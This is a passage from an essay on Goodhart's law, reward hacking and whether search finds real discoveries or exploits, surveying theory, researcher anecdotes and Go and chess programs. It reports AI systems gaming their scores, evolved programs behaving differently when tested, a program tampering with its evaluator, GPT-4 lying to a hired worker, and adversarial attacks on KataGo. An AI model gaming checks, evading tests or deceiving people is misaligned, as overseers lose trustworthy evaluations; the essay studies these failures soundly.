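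Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of both results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They consider all candidates that score above some threshold and let the threshold rise without limit. The expected true value of those candidates falls back to the average of all candidates if value and error are independent, the error is heavy-tailed (extreme errors are not very rare) and the value's tail is sufficiently lighter. Selection then achieves nothing, which is what "catastrophic" means here. As the earlier essay notes, independent error can't make the selected candidates worse than average. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, their expected true value grows without limit.

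Heavy tails can also make search more reliable. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the measure becomes an excellent guide to the goal at extreme values. If a few discoveries are far better than anything else and errors stay modest, an extreme score is good evidence of a discovery.

Their results are much less encouraging when the goal is limited and the error is heavy-tailed. They estimate that even when the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, selecting more narrowly than the top 14 percent can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, and a search that keeps the best of a million candidates is far more selective than that.

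### When the error depends on the candidate

Independence is probably the weakest assumption in these calculations. Kwa and colleagues give an example without heavy tails. The evaluator scores most candidates exactly, but for those within one standard deviation of the average, it adds normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. A score of 10 almost certainly belongs to one of these mediocre candidates, because a true value of 10 is far rarer than an error of that size. Even under very strong selection, the true value of the top scorers will average no more than about 1.

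Dependence between value and error is not always this damaging. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study the case where the two are jointly normal but correlated. If value varies more than error, selecting for a high score still raises true value without limit. But they also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors tend to come with low values, and selection drives true value towards its minimum.

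El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a similar failure in a recommender system. The objective correctly captured what a simulated user liked but underestimated how much past recommendations would change the user's preferences. Across candidate algorithms, scores on the objective had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. Yet of 100,000 algorithms, the one that scored highest on the objective, at 61,099, had a true satisfaction score of only 986, while the best true score was 56,539. They caution that such a simple simulation isn't compelling evidence about what happens in practice.

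Kwa and colleagues tested two real evaluators, both reward models trained to predict how people would rate a piece of text. The scores of text written by a language model looked roughly normally distributed, while those of random text were normal for one reward model and ambiguous for the other. A direct search for high-scoring text found nothing extreme enough to produce the catastrophic effect. Yet earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found that training too hard against small reward models lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that error and value are not independent. Even if an evaluator's errors are usually modest, one also has to know which candidates it gets wrong.

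### Rare exploits and rarer discoveries

In some problems, scoring is closer to all-or-nothing. Suppose one candidate in a million is an exploit, one in a hundred million is a real discovery, and both receive the same high score. A search that draws candidates at random will find about 100 exploits for every discovery, so the probability that its first high-scoring candidate is an exploit is 100/101, or about 99 percent.

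The designers' surprise doesn't change this figure if they foresaw neither the exploits nor the discovery. Drawing more candidates doesn't change it either, though it does make it likelier that the search will eventually find a discovery as well. Repairing the objective or adding an independent check does change it:

| Change | Exploits per discovery | Chance that a high score is an exploit |
|---|---|---|
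| None | 100 | 99% |
| Repairs remove 90% of exploits | 10 | 91% |
| Repairs remove 99% of exploits | 1 | 50% |
| A check passes every discovery and 1 exploit in 100 | 1 | 50% |
| The same check also rejects half of all discoveries | 2 | 67% |
| Repairs remove 99%, and the first check then passes 1 in 100 of the rest | 0.01 | 1% |

Repairing the objective to remove nine tenths of the exploits barely helps, because exploits were so much more common than genuine solutions to begin with. Combining a repair with a check works far better, provided the check catches exploits that the repair missed. For example, if a design wins by exploiting a bug in a simulator, running it through the same simulator again will not expose the exploit.

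The calculation also assumes that the search picks candidates without learning from earlier results. A search that learns from its successes may do worse, because it will probably find an exploit after about a million candidates and start producing variations on it. It may then never examine the hundred million or so candidates it would need to make a discovery. In that case, checking results at the end is too late, and the designers have to repair the objective and start again.

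These frequencies are invented, and the theory doesn't determine the real ones. If discoveries were a hundred times as common as exploits, the first high score would, by the same calculation, be a discovery 99 percent of the time.

### Objectives that cannot mislead

It would be useful to have an objective that might leave things out but could never reward a change for the worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when this is possible. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Let J₁ be a policy's expected total reward under the objective and J₂ its expected total reward under the goal. The objective is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

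J₁(π) > J₁(π′) but J₂(π) < J₂(π′).

If no such pair exists, the objective is unhackable. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable objective may ignore some differences that matter to the goal.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. An objective that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen, because a choice of rooms that scores higher on it is never worth less to the owner. An objective that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner.

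The first objective stops being safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The objective scores the attic policy 0.6 and the kitchen policy 0, but the owner values them at 0.6 and 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is nearly unavoidable. If a robot may choose its actions with any probabilities, an objective can be unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the goal does, it gives them all the same score, or the goal itself ranks them all equally. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the robot takes each action in each situation. If the objective's weights and the goal's weights rank policies differently, some small change in the robot's behaviour will raise one sum and lower the other. The problem remains even among policies that score close to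 the maximum.

The proof assumes finitely many situations and actions, rewards that depend only on the current situation and action, and a set of policies that can vary continuously. The last assumption matters most for search. For any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always an unhackable objective that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the goal. The near-impossibility result therefore doesn't apply to a program choosing from a finite list of timetables. But knowing that such an objective exists doesn't much help a programmer who has to write it without a complete account of the goal.

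Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is also very strict. An objective is hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if the difference is tiny or no search would ever find them. The definition also counts policies that score badly on the objective but would serve the goal very well, such as a robot solving climate change while learning to wash dishes, which they note is very unlikely. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built faulty objectives by hand and found that training led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

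Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a more forgiving standard. They start with an objective that correlates with the goal under some baseline policy, such as typical human driving. They call it reward hacking only when a policy optimised for that objective does worse on the goal than the baseline. If the baseline is random choice, the 1/x³ error in the earlier calculation doesn't cause reward hacking, because the winner is still slightly better than average. The search is still a waste of effort, so an objective can be safe by this standard and useless for discovery.

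### Replies to the sceptic

The sceptical argument applies only when there is a gap between the objective and the goal. A correctly judged win at Go has no such gap, and more search can't create one. Formal proofs are similar, and *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* mentions them as a case where good work may be easier to evaluate. The search itself can still go wrong, because a Go program uses its own estimates to decide which positions are promising, and these can be wrong even though the final result is exact. Such errors can make the program lose games, but they can't make a loss count as a win.

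Another reply is that finding an exploit can take skill. Weak algorithms can't find the intricate exploits that Krakovna and colleagues expect from strong ones, so finding them is evidence of a powerful search. This answers anyone who thinks exploits show that a search is stupid, but it doesn't help much with the claim about valid solutions, because skill at finding bugs in a simulator may not carry over to designing things that work outside it. Some exploits also take no skill to find. If random sampling finds an exploit within a few thousand attempts, as it would with double-booked timetables, the exploit is good evidence only of a careless objective.

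The most useful reply to the sceptic is that people can check results after the search. Even at 100 exploits per discovery, a designer who can check results easily and reliably will find the discovery by checking about a hundred results. The sceptic's 99 percent is a reason to distrust an unchecked result, but it doesn't show that search can't find new solutions. Skalse and colleagues, who consider learned rewards almost certainly hackable, similarly recommend using such rewards to learn a policy in a safe, controlled setting and then validating the policy before deployment.

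A check of this kind must measure something the objective left out, and the search must not have trained against it. If the designers feed its results back into the search and run it again, the check becomes part of the objective, and the search can start to find the check's faults too.

Some checks also take much more work than others. Anyone can see whether the red block is on top of the blue one, and a few lines of code will find every double-booked teacher. It is much harder to check a recommender system whose objective is based on a wrong assumption about how users will change, because the error may not show until people have used the system for months.

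## First-hand reports of surprising behaviour

Theory doesn't settle how often real searches make discoveries and how often they find exploits. Researchers' accounts of their own experiments can help answer this, but many are never published. A researcher whose program exploits a bug usually fixes the bug, reruns the experiment and publishes only the final version.

Two groups have tried to collect first-hand reports of surprising behaviour. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues sent a call to mailing lists for people who work on digital evolution, a field that covers both evolutionary search and artificial worlds in which programs copy themselves and compete. They chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, a selection they call "greatest hits", and the people who contributed them became co-authors. The collection appeared in the journal *Artificial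 Life* in 2020.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, extended the idea to the rest of AI. Of their 26 anecdotes, 16 are newly documented and 10 come from interviews, blog posts and papers. They advertised for anecdotes on social media and through their own networks, and wrote to researchers who had told them a good story before. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune worked on both collections, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

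Dharna and colleagues wanted surprises that arose during other work, so they mostly left out staged tests, in which researchers build a situation to see whether a model will deceive or threaten someone. They made an exception for a safety test in which the language model GPT-4 told a worker on a hiring website that it had a vision impairment, so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. The researchers suggested hiring someone, and one of them relayed the messages, but the model came up with the lie itself. Early press reports gave the impression that hiring someone was also the model's idea, which shows why it helps to have an account from the people who ran the experiment.

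### Scores that miss the goal

In one of the ten older cases, OpenAI wanted a program that raced a boat well. It used the game's score as the objective, assuming that the score would reflect progress towards the finish. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting targets that kept reappearing. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, yet scored more than it could have by finishing the race normally.

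Dharna and colleagues think the program would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had lacked a lagoon. They don't describe testing this, but if they are right, the same scoring rule could have looked sound on another course.

The objective can also differ from the goal when a person judges the results. In another OpenAI experiment, a robot hand had to grasp an object. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that looked closer to success. The program learned its reward from these choices, so its objective was to look successful to the viewer. Every clip showed the scene from a single angle, so a hand placed between the camera and the object seemed to be holding it, and the program learned to put the hand there. The researchers then added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

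Charles Ofria, a computer scientist, had trouble with a check he had built into his search. He was studying how self-copying programs cope with frequent mutations, and he wanted to stop the population from getting faster at copying, because that would confuse the results. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. The system deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent, but it measured speed only during the test.

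Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some programs had evolved to stop copying when those inputs appeared, so they passed the test and then copied quickly in the main population. Selection is enough to explain this behaviour, which Lehman and colleagues compare to playing dead in front of a predator. The check deleted only the fast mutants that copied themselves during the test.

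Ofria changed the test inputs to match those of the main environment. This helped, but programs then evolved to perform the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. A program that performs such a task half the time has an even chance of passing the test, and the survivors can then copy faster. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any program that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

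### Surfing on boxes

In hide-and-seek experiments at OpenAI, the objective correctly measured who had won, but the simulator was faulty. Two teams of agents played in a virtual playground with movable boxes, ramps and walls. Hiders earned rewards for staying out of sight and seekers for finding them. The researchers wanted to see the kinds of strategy a person might invent there.

The first playground had no edges, so the hiders, who had a head start, picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. After the researchers enclosed the area and penalised agents for leaving it, hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes, and seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls.

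Later, seekers learned to push a box up to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. The simulator let agents apply a force to themselves even when they weren't on the ground, so a seeker on top of a box could propel itself across the playground. The hiders also found a bug, which let them push ramps through a corner of the outer wall so that the seekers couldn't use them.

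The barricades and the box surfing emerged from the same training with the same rewards. The researchers welcomed one and regarded the other as a bug, but the score did not reflect that difference.

### The walker that did not use its feet

Rules that help a search can also prevent it from finding some solutions. In a standard test for learning algorithms, a simulated humanoid has to move forward as fast as possible. Researchers usually end an attempt once the torso drops below a certain height, since a robot that has fallen over rarely gets much further. This saves computing time and makes learning easier. Reinforcement learning algorithms evaluate an action by the rewards that follow it, so ten seconds of good walking might get little credit if the robot then thrashed on the floor for the rest of the attempt.

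Sumeet Batra and colleagues wondered what would happen without the height limit. Their algorithm looks for many different ways of moving instead of a single best one. Its behaviour descriptor recorded the share of time each foot spent on the ground, from 1 for a foot that never lifts to 0 for a foot that never touches down. They had assumed that 0 for both feet was impossible. With the limit gone, the humanoid fell over immediately and pushed itself along on its hips with its torso and hands in the air, and both feet scored close to 0.

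No search could have found this gait under the old rule, because every attempt at it would have ended as soon as the torso dropped. A human assumption had excluded a working solution before the search began.

Whether the hip gait is a discovery or an exploit depends on the goal. The gait provides the forward motion and variety in foot contact that the objective rewarded, but it would disappoint someone who wanted a robot that walks. Dharna and colleagues call it an exploit and group it with faults in the environment.

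Yet Lehman and colleagues had earlier counted a very similar result as a legitimate solution. Researchers used an evolutionary search to find the fastest gait for a six-legged robot at every combination of foot contact. They thought no gait was possible without foot contact, but the search found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. They wanted a wide range of gaits so that the robot could keep moving with broken legs, which makes walking on elbows easier to accept as useful.

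The hip gait is weaker evidence about what people could conceive. Some babies shuffle on their bottoms before they can walk, so people can conceive of moving without using their feet. The researchers had not connected that idea with their humanoid. The gait also worked only in a simulator, so we can't tell whether a real robot could move this way without wearing out its hips.

### The hallucinated Oracle

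NetHack is a 1987 dungeon game full of monsters and traps. Martin Klissarov and colleagues tasked an agent with finding the Oracle, a character who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. Earlier methods had often failed at this. To guide the agent, they trained a reward model to reproduce a language model's judgments of what counts as progress in the game.

The agent succeeded in 40 percent of attempts, far better than anyone had managed before. But when the researchers looked at how it played, they saw it had never left the first level. It hunted for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it, which causes hallucinations. While a character hallucinates, the game displays every monster as a different one, chosen at random at each step. Often, a monster beside the agent eventually appeared as the Oracle.

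The goal was to travel down to the Oracle, but the evaluator checked only whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent, which meant that waiting could work very well. If the game chose evenly among 400 kinds of monster, one monster that stayed beside the agent for 1,000 steps would have a 92 percent chance of appearing as the Oracle at least once.

The algorithms researchers had previously tested in this environment had not found the trick. Klissarov and colleagues suspect that the language model's guidance made the agent explore more deeply and so come across rarer features of the game. Their explanation fits Krakovna and colleagues' prediction that better algorithms will find intricate exploits that poorer ones miss. But it remains a guess, because one agent's success doesn't isolate the effect of the guidance.

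An experiment with Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build tools, suggests that guidance can also steer an agent away from exploits. OpenAI researchers trained a model to imitate videos of human play, then trained it further with rewards for obtaining items. A glitch makes an item appear in the player's inventory that the player never crafted. The item is useless, but the evaluator counted it. An agent that started from the model of general human play learned to use the glitch and never learned the steps to make a pickaxe.

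A second agent began from a model trained only on the first few minutes of human games, when players reliably make basic tools. It did not exploit the glitch. The researchers attribute this to its strong existing tendency to craft tools properly, since real tools led to larger rewards later on. If so, the content of the human prior matters as well as its strength, because both agents had learned from people but the second had learned to craft tools more consistently.

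### Why the shares are not rates

Dharna and colleagues sort their 26 cases into five groups, which they say overlap. One group covers foundation models, which are large models trained on very broad data. Language models are the best-known kind.

| Group | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman or optimal play | 4 | Move 37; surprisingly large bets by the poker program Libratus |
| Faults in the score | 6 | The boat; the robot hand |
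| Faults in the environment | 6 | Box surfing; the hip gait |
| Foundation models | 6 | The hallucinated Oracle; the Minecraft glitch |
| Science | 4 | New mathematics from FunSearch; an unexpected quantum optics experiment |

Adding up the second and third groups doesn't give even a reliable minimum for the number of exploits. Together they contain 12 of the 26 surprising results, or 46 percent, but the hip gait is disputed, and FunSearch appears under science although it both found new mathematics and tampered with its evaluator.

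The selection of cases is a bigger problem. The call for anecdotes asked for stories in which AI surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". Suppose 10,000 experiments produce 300 surprising valid solutions and 100 surprising exploits, and the rest go as expected. If researchers send in 2 percent of the valid solutions and 12 percent of the exploits, the collection will contain 6 valid solutions and 12 exploits. Exploits will make up two thirds of the stories, though they were a quarter of the surprises and 1 percent of the experiments.

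These numbers are invented, and the bias could also be in the opposite direction, because people can't submit exploits they haven't noticed. Klissarov and colleagues noticed theirs because they examined the agent's games as well as its success rate. A less careful team might have published the 40 percent as a success.

Lehman and colleagues write that the most common kind of surprise in digital evolution is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select for and what they selected for. This is the judgement of experienced researchers, but they didn't count cases. They propose a survey of how often researchers are surprised, which would be a start, although it would rely on self-reports.

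Measuring how often surprising behaviour occurs requires counting the runs in which nothing interesting happened. One experiment in the collection did this on a small scale. Richard Lenski and colleagues let many separate populations of self-copying programs evolve to see whether any would develop a function that tests whether two numbers are equal. About half did, but that rate applies to a single function in one artificial world.

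### One process, two kinds of result

Dharna and colleagues conclude that the same optimisation process produces both breakthroughs and exploits, and that it "does not distinguish between a brilliant insight and a clever loophole". The best support for this conclusion comes from cases in which researchers fixed the scoring and kept the same kind of search.

Peter Whidden trained an agent to play the video game Pokémon Red and rewarded it for seeing screens unlike earlier ones. The agent stayed in the first town, where animated water and flowers kept producing slightly new screens. When Whidden required a bigger difference for a reward, the agent began to explore the rest of the map. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures, rewarding them for speed over the ground, and got tall, rigid creatures that gained speed by falling over. After he let each creature settle before measuring its speed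 and fixed other faults in the simulator, the search produced many genuine ways of moving.

In these cases, repairing the score was enough to stop the exploits. It would not have been enough if the exploits came from a defective kind of search. The cases are therefore good evidence that the same process produces both exploits and valid solutions, though they don't show that the two are equally common.

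Dharna and colleagues also argue that the game-playing cases show AI creating new knowledge, but one of the four is weak evidence. Agents trained on a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal discovered how to extort points from an opponent, a strategy theorists had described about a decade earlier. Dharna and colleagues point out that the machine would have been first if the timing had been slightly different. That is true, but if people and a machine reach the same strategy within about ten years of each other, it is hard to argue that people would never have conceived it.

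### What a single case can establish

One case is enough to prove that evolved programs can surprise researchers. In *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution*, Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013) studied self-copying programs that evolved to follow a trail of nutrients. As Lehman and colleagues retell it, the programs could sense food beneath them and the direction of the next turn, but not the end of the trail. Programs lost points for leaving the trail, so the researchers expected even the best one to take one step too many. But in one run, a program evolved a way to count its steps, stopped at the right number and got a perfect score.

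Grabowski and colleagues worked out how the step counter operated and traced the changes that had led to it, which rules out luck or a scoring error. One run is enough to show that evolution can produce a step counter, but it gives little idea of how often that would happen again.

In one case collected by Dharna and colleagues, a program that was supposed to set equally fair challenges for two agents apparently learned to tell them apart and gave one of them harder challenges. The researchers never fully worked out how it did so.

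A case report is weakest as evidence that no human would have thought of the solution. Lehman and colleagues define surprise as a result that differs greatly from what the experimenter expected, and they argue that experimenters are well placed to report it. They probably are, but their surprise depends on their own expectations. Mario Krenn, for example, was astonished when his search for quantum optics experiments produced a technique that other physicists had already invented in the early 1990s.

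Better evidence comes from a task that many people have already attempted, such as the Atari game Q*bert. Researchers at the University of Freiburg used an evolutionary search to maximize the game's score. The search found a sequence of moves that completed the first level without triggering the next one. The platforms began to blink and the points kept accumulating, which raised the best published score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. People had played Q*bert for decades, many of them for high scores, and had apparently missed this bug. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about it either. Because the points came from a fault in the game, the case shows that people can overlook an exploit for decades, but it doesn't show that they had overlooked a better way to play.

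## Games with exact rules

The boat race and Q\*bert are games too, but in both a player could score many points without playing well. In Go and chess, winning under the rules is both the objective and the goal, so a new way of winning is valid by definition, however strange it looks. Go is a good test of whether people would have found it, because professionals have devoted their working lives to the game for generations, they all want to win, and they keep records of what they play.

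The rules determine the result of a game, though, not the quality of each move, and a player can win despite a bad move. To credit a win to one move, someone has to estimate how the game would have gone without it, and that estimate can be wrong.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

AlphaGo combined a tree search with two neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting many internal numbers. The policy network gave each legal move a probability. DeepMind first trained it to predict human moves, using about 30 million moves from 160,000 online games between strong players, and then improved it through self-play. The value network estimated the chance of winning from a given position.

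The search followed a line of moves into the future, evaluated the position at the end, and updated its estimate of every move along the line. It repeated this many thousands of times and then played the move it had examined most often. In simplified form, it chose what to examine next by picking the move with the highest total of

average value so far + P × √N / (1 + n).

Here P is the policy network's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has examined that move, and N is the total for all moves from that position.

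Suppose the search is choosing between a familiar move with P = 0.5 and an unusual one with P = 0.01. The familiar move's value stays at 0.50, and the untried move's value counts as 0. The search examines the familiar move about 2,600 times before it tries the unusual one, because the second term for the unusual move doesn't reach 0.01 × 51 = 0.51 until then. If the unusual move has a value of 0.60, the search keeps returning to it. After roughly another 2,600 examinations, the search has examined the unusual move more often than the familiar one. A policy learned from people therefore delays an unusual move but doesn't rule it out, provided the search has enough time.

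### Move 37

Move 37 of the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone to press it towards the edge. Go teachers tell their pupils to play this move only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, said in an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote that some players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake.

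*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo produced the estimate that a human would play the move one time in 10,000. The estimate is better evidence than a commentator's astonishment because AlphaGo had learned to predict human moves from a very large sample. But the sample came from online games, not from games between players of Lee Sedol's rank, and it is hard to check whether such a small probability is accurate.

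Silver credits Move 37 with winning the game. The professional An Younggil also admired the move, but in his account it did not decide the result by itself. He called Lee's reply "exquisite" and thought that control of the game changed hands several times before the endgame.

Some of AlphaGo's other moves looked strange because players often treat a bigger lead as a sign of better play, though the rules give no credit for it. The program maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin, so it would prefer a 99 percent chance of winning by a point and a half to an 80 percent chance of winning by 20 points. Late in the same game, commentators took AlphaGo's move 167 for a blunder that gave Lee a chance, but An suggested that such a slack move might be a declaration of victory.

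### Removing the human games

AlphaGo had learned from people, so Move 37 can't show how far a search would get without them. DeepMind tested that with AlphaGo Zero, which it announced in October 2017. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned only from games against itself, playing 4.9 million in the first three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. After 40 days of training, it won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 games in a row against professionals.

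The 100 to 0 result does not isolate the effect of the human games, since AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. For a closer comparison, DeepMind trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. That network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program overtook it in playing strength within a day. This compares imitation with self-play, so AlphaGo Master is a better guide to the value of a human starting point. It learned from human games first and then trained by a method much like AlphaGo Zero's. However, it also kept some hand-built features, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the human games either. Together, the comparisons suggest that human examples helped early but not in the long run, which is consistent with Sutton's bitter lesson.

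The sequences the program learned during training are more informative than its scores. Silver recalls that it rediscovered the joseki, the standard corner sequences that players had refined over many centuries. It had no access to human games, so the rediscovery shows that much of human Go was more than habit. Later in training, it dropped some joseki in favour of sequences people didn't know, which shows that players had settled on some too early. Professionals now study the new sequences.

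Mok Jin-seok, who directed South Korea's national team, said after seeing a few games that AlphaGo Zero played more like a human than its predecessors had. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports something similar about AlphaZero, which applied the same approach to Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. Its network was trained without human chess games, yet researchers could identify many human chess concepts in its internal activity. Training without human examples mostly produced ideas people already had, along with some they lacked.

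DeepMind still supplied a substantial human prior:

- the rules, including how to score a finished game;
- a grid of points as the input, with each player's stones over the last eight positions;
- a network design suited to grids;
- the knowledge that rotating or reflecting a Go board changes nothing;
- the tree search itself, and the choice of Go as the problem.

The psychologist Gary Marcus warned that such choices might contain implicit knowledge of how to build machines for problems like Go. AlphaZero's success at chess and shogi partly answers him, although those are also board games with exact rules. None of the choices on the list favors one corner sequence over another. This matters for novelty because it means the program found where to play through search, even though people had decided how it would look at a board.

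### What Go players did afterwards

Strong Go programs became publicly available in 2017, and professionals began to train with them. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured how professional play changed. They examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For each one, the superhuman program KataGo chose its own best move in the same position and estimated the chance of winning after either choice. The professional's move scores 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so if KataGo gives its own move a 52 percent chance and the professional's move 49 percent, the professional's move scores 97.

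Professional play hardly improved in the 66 years to 2016, and then it improved sharply. Shin and colleagues also looked for the first move in each game that created a sequence absent from all earlier games in the database. After 2016, these moves began to come earlier in the game, even though they should come later as the number of recorded games grows.

The regression by Shin and colleagues allows for the player and the stage of the game. From its coefficients, one can work out how quality changed for familiar moves and for these new ones. The figures are percentage points of winning chance, relative to familiar moves in the earlier period:

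| | Before superhuman programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| New moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

New moves improved by 1.11 points, nearly twice as much as familiar ones. Before the programs arrived, professionals' new moves were usually worse than familiar ones. Afterwards the gap almost disappeared, but new moves were still slightly worse on average, so the figures don't show that novelty by itself improves play.

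Memorising the programs' moves can't fully explain the players' improvement, because it also appears among the 60 percent of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and between moves 21 and 50, by which time nearly every game has reached a position with no precedent. Shin and colleagues also added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the database, dated as if they had been played before the human games. If people had been copying such sequences, their moves would no longer have counted as new, but the trend barely changed.

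Comparing one period with another can't rule out other causes. *Computers and chess masters* describes a useful check, a study of Go players in the South Korean army who had no access to the programs. They did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The measure of quality also has a weakness, because people who train with one strong program may learn to evaluate positions in ways that match another program's evaluations. If KataGo's evaluation of some kind of position is wrong, a player who learns the same mistake will appear to improve.

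The effect on opening play looks smaller over a longer period. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024 and found only a "modest, short-lived disruption" in the distribution of opening moves. The two studies are compatible because Beheim concentrates on the first two moves, where there is little room for invention. He also found a burst of new openings in the first decades of the twentieth century, which people produced without any machine.

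People may also have been approaching the programs' style already. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites an analysis in which a program similar to AlphaGo Zero replayed 300 years of human games. The later the game, the more often the human move matched the program's choice, and matches rose steeply after 2017. Perhaps professionals would eventually have found much of what the programs found. But the flat record from 1950 to 2016, when many able people were trying to improve, is good evidence that they would not have conceived some of these ideas within a realistic time.

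### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Go players had to work out for themselves what the programs were doing. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract unfamiliar ideas from AlphaZero's network and teach them to people directly. They represented a concept as a weighted combination of the activity of artificial neurons in the network. To find one, they looked for a combination, using as few neurons as possible, whose value stayed higher throughout the line of play the search chose than in lines it rejected, or lower if the plan was to avoid something.

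The next test removed the 97.6 percent of candidates that were not teachable. A concept counted as teachable if an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from examples of it and then choose the right moves in new positions. Another test removed 27.1 percent of the rest because they were not easier to reconstruct from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in grandmasters' games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

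| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, provoking Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour weakened the defences around Black's king by drawing the pawn forward. White could then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a poor trade, and come out ahead. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose.

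Chess players already knew every idea in this plan. Schut and colleagues think the novelty was in combining them in a position where human principles favored a different approach, which is close to Boden's combinational creativity. One grandmaster called a continuation of this kind "not natural", and another said an idea was hard to spot even after seeing the solution.

The rise from 25 to 47 percent is weaker evidence than it appears, because the experiment had only four participants and no comparison group that practised on other difficult positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may have learned to look for counterintuitive moves in general rather than learning the particular concepts. Performance rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. Each round had only about four puzzles per concept, so the lack of improvement on the other five can't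 show that those concepts are beyond human understanding.

Go and chess programs found valid ideas that people had not found in centuries of play, and people then learned many of them. The evidence therefore supports "never conceive" in the sense of ideas people had not thought of, but it does not show that there are good moves people could not grasp.

### Blind spots in superhuman programs

The strategies that let amateurs beat superhuman Go programs also came from a search. In 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat it.

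The attacker's best-known strategy is to let KataGo surround a small group of stones with a ring, then surround the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses a large part of the board. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games without computer help during play.

Self-play explains how such a weakness can persist. The goal is a program that can beat anyone, but the program is trained to beat copies of itself. If none of the copies builds such a ring, the program never loses a game that would correct its mistake. So even with exact rules, the choice of opponents can make the training objective differ from the goal.

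A later study by Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on positions that contain such rings, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every defended program. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring.

These wins are as valid as Move 37, because the rules of Go award them to the attacker. So the attacking search also found something that people had missed, and people could learn it too. But the strategy is useful only against programs with this blind spot, since a competent human opponent would see the danger. The blind spot probably has little effect on Shin and colleagues' results, because professionals rarely create such positions in their first 60 moves. But it does show that a high rating from KataGo doesn't prove a move is good.

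### When success depends on the other players

Poker also has exact rules, but the players can't see each other's cards. In 2017, a program called Libratus beat leading professionals at a two-player form of the game, partly through overbets, which are bets larger than the pot. People had already thought of overbetting, but Noam Brown, who helped build Libratus, recalls that good players ignored it because they associated it with bad players who bet everything for no reason. Libratus found when overbetting works and with which hands, and high-stakes players have since adopted the tactic.

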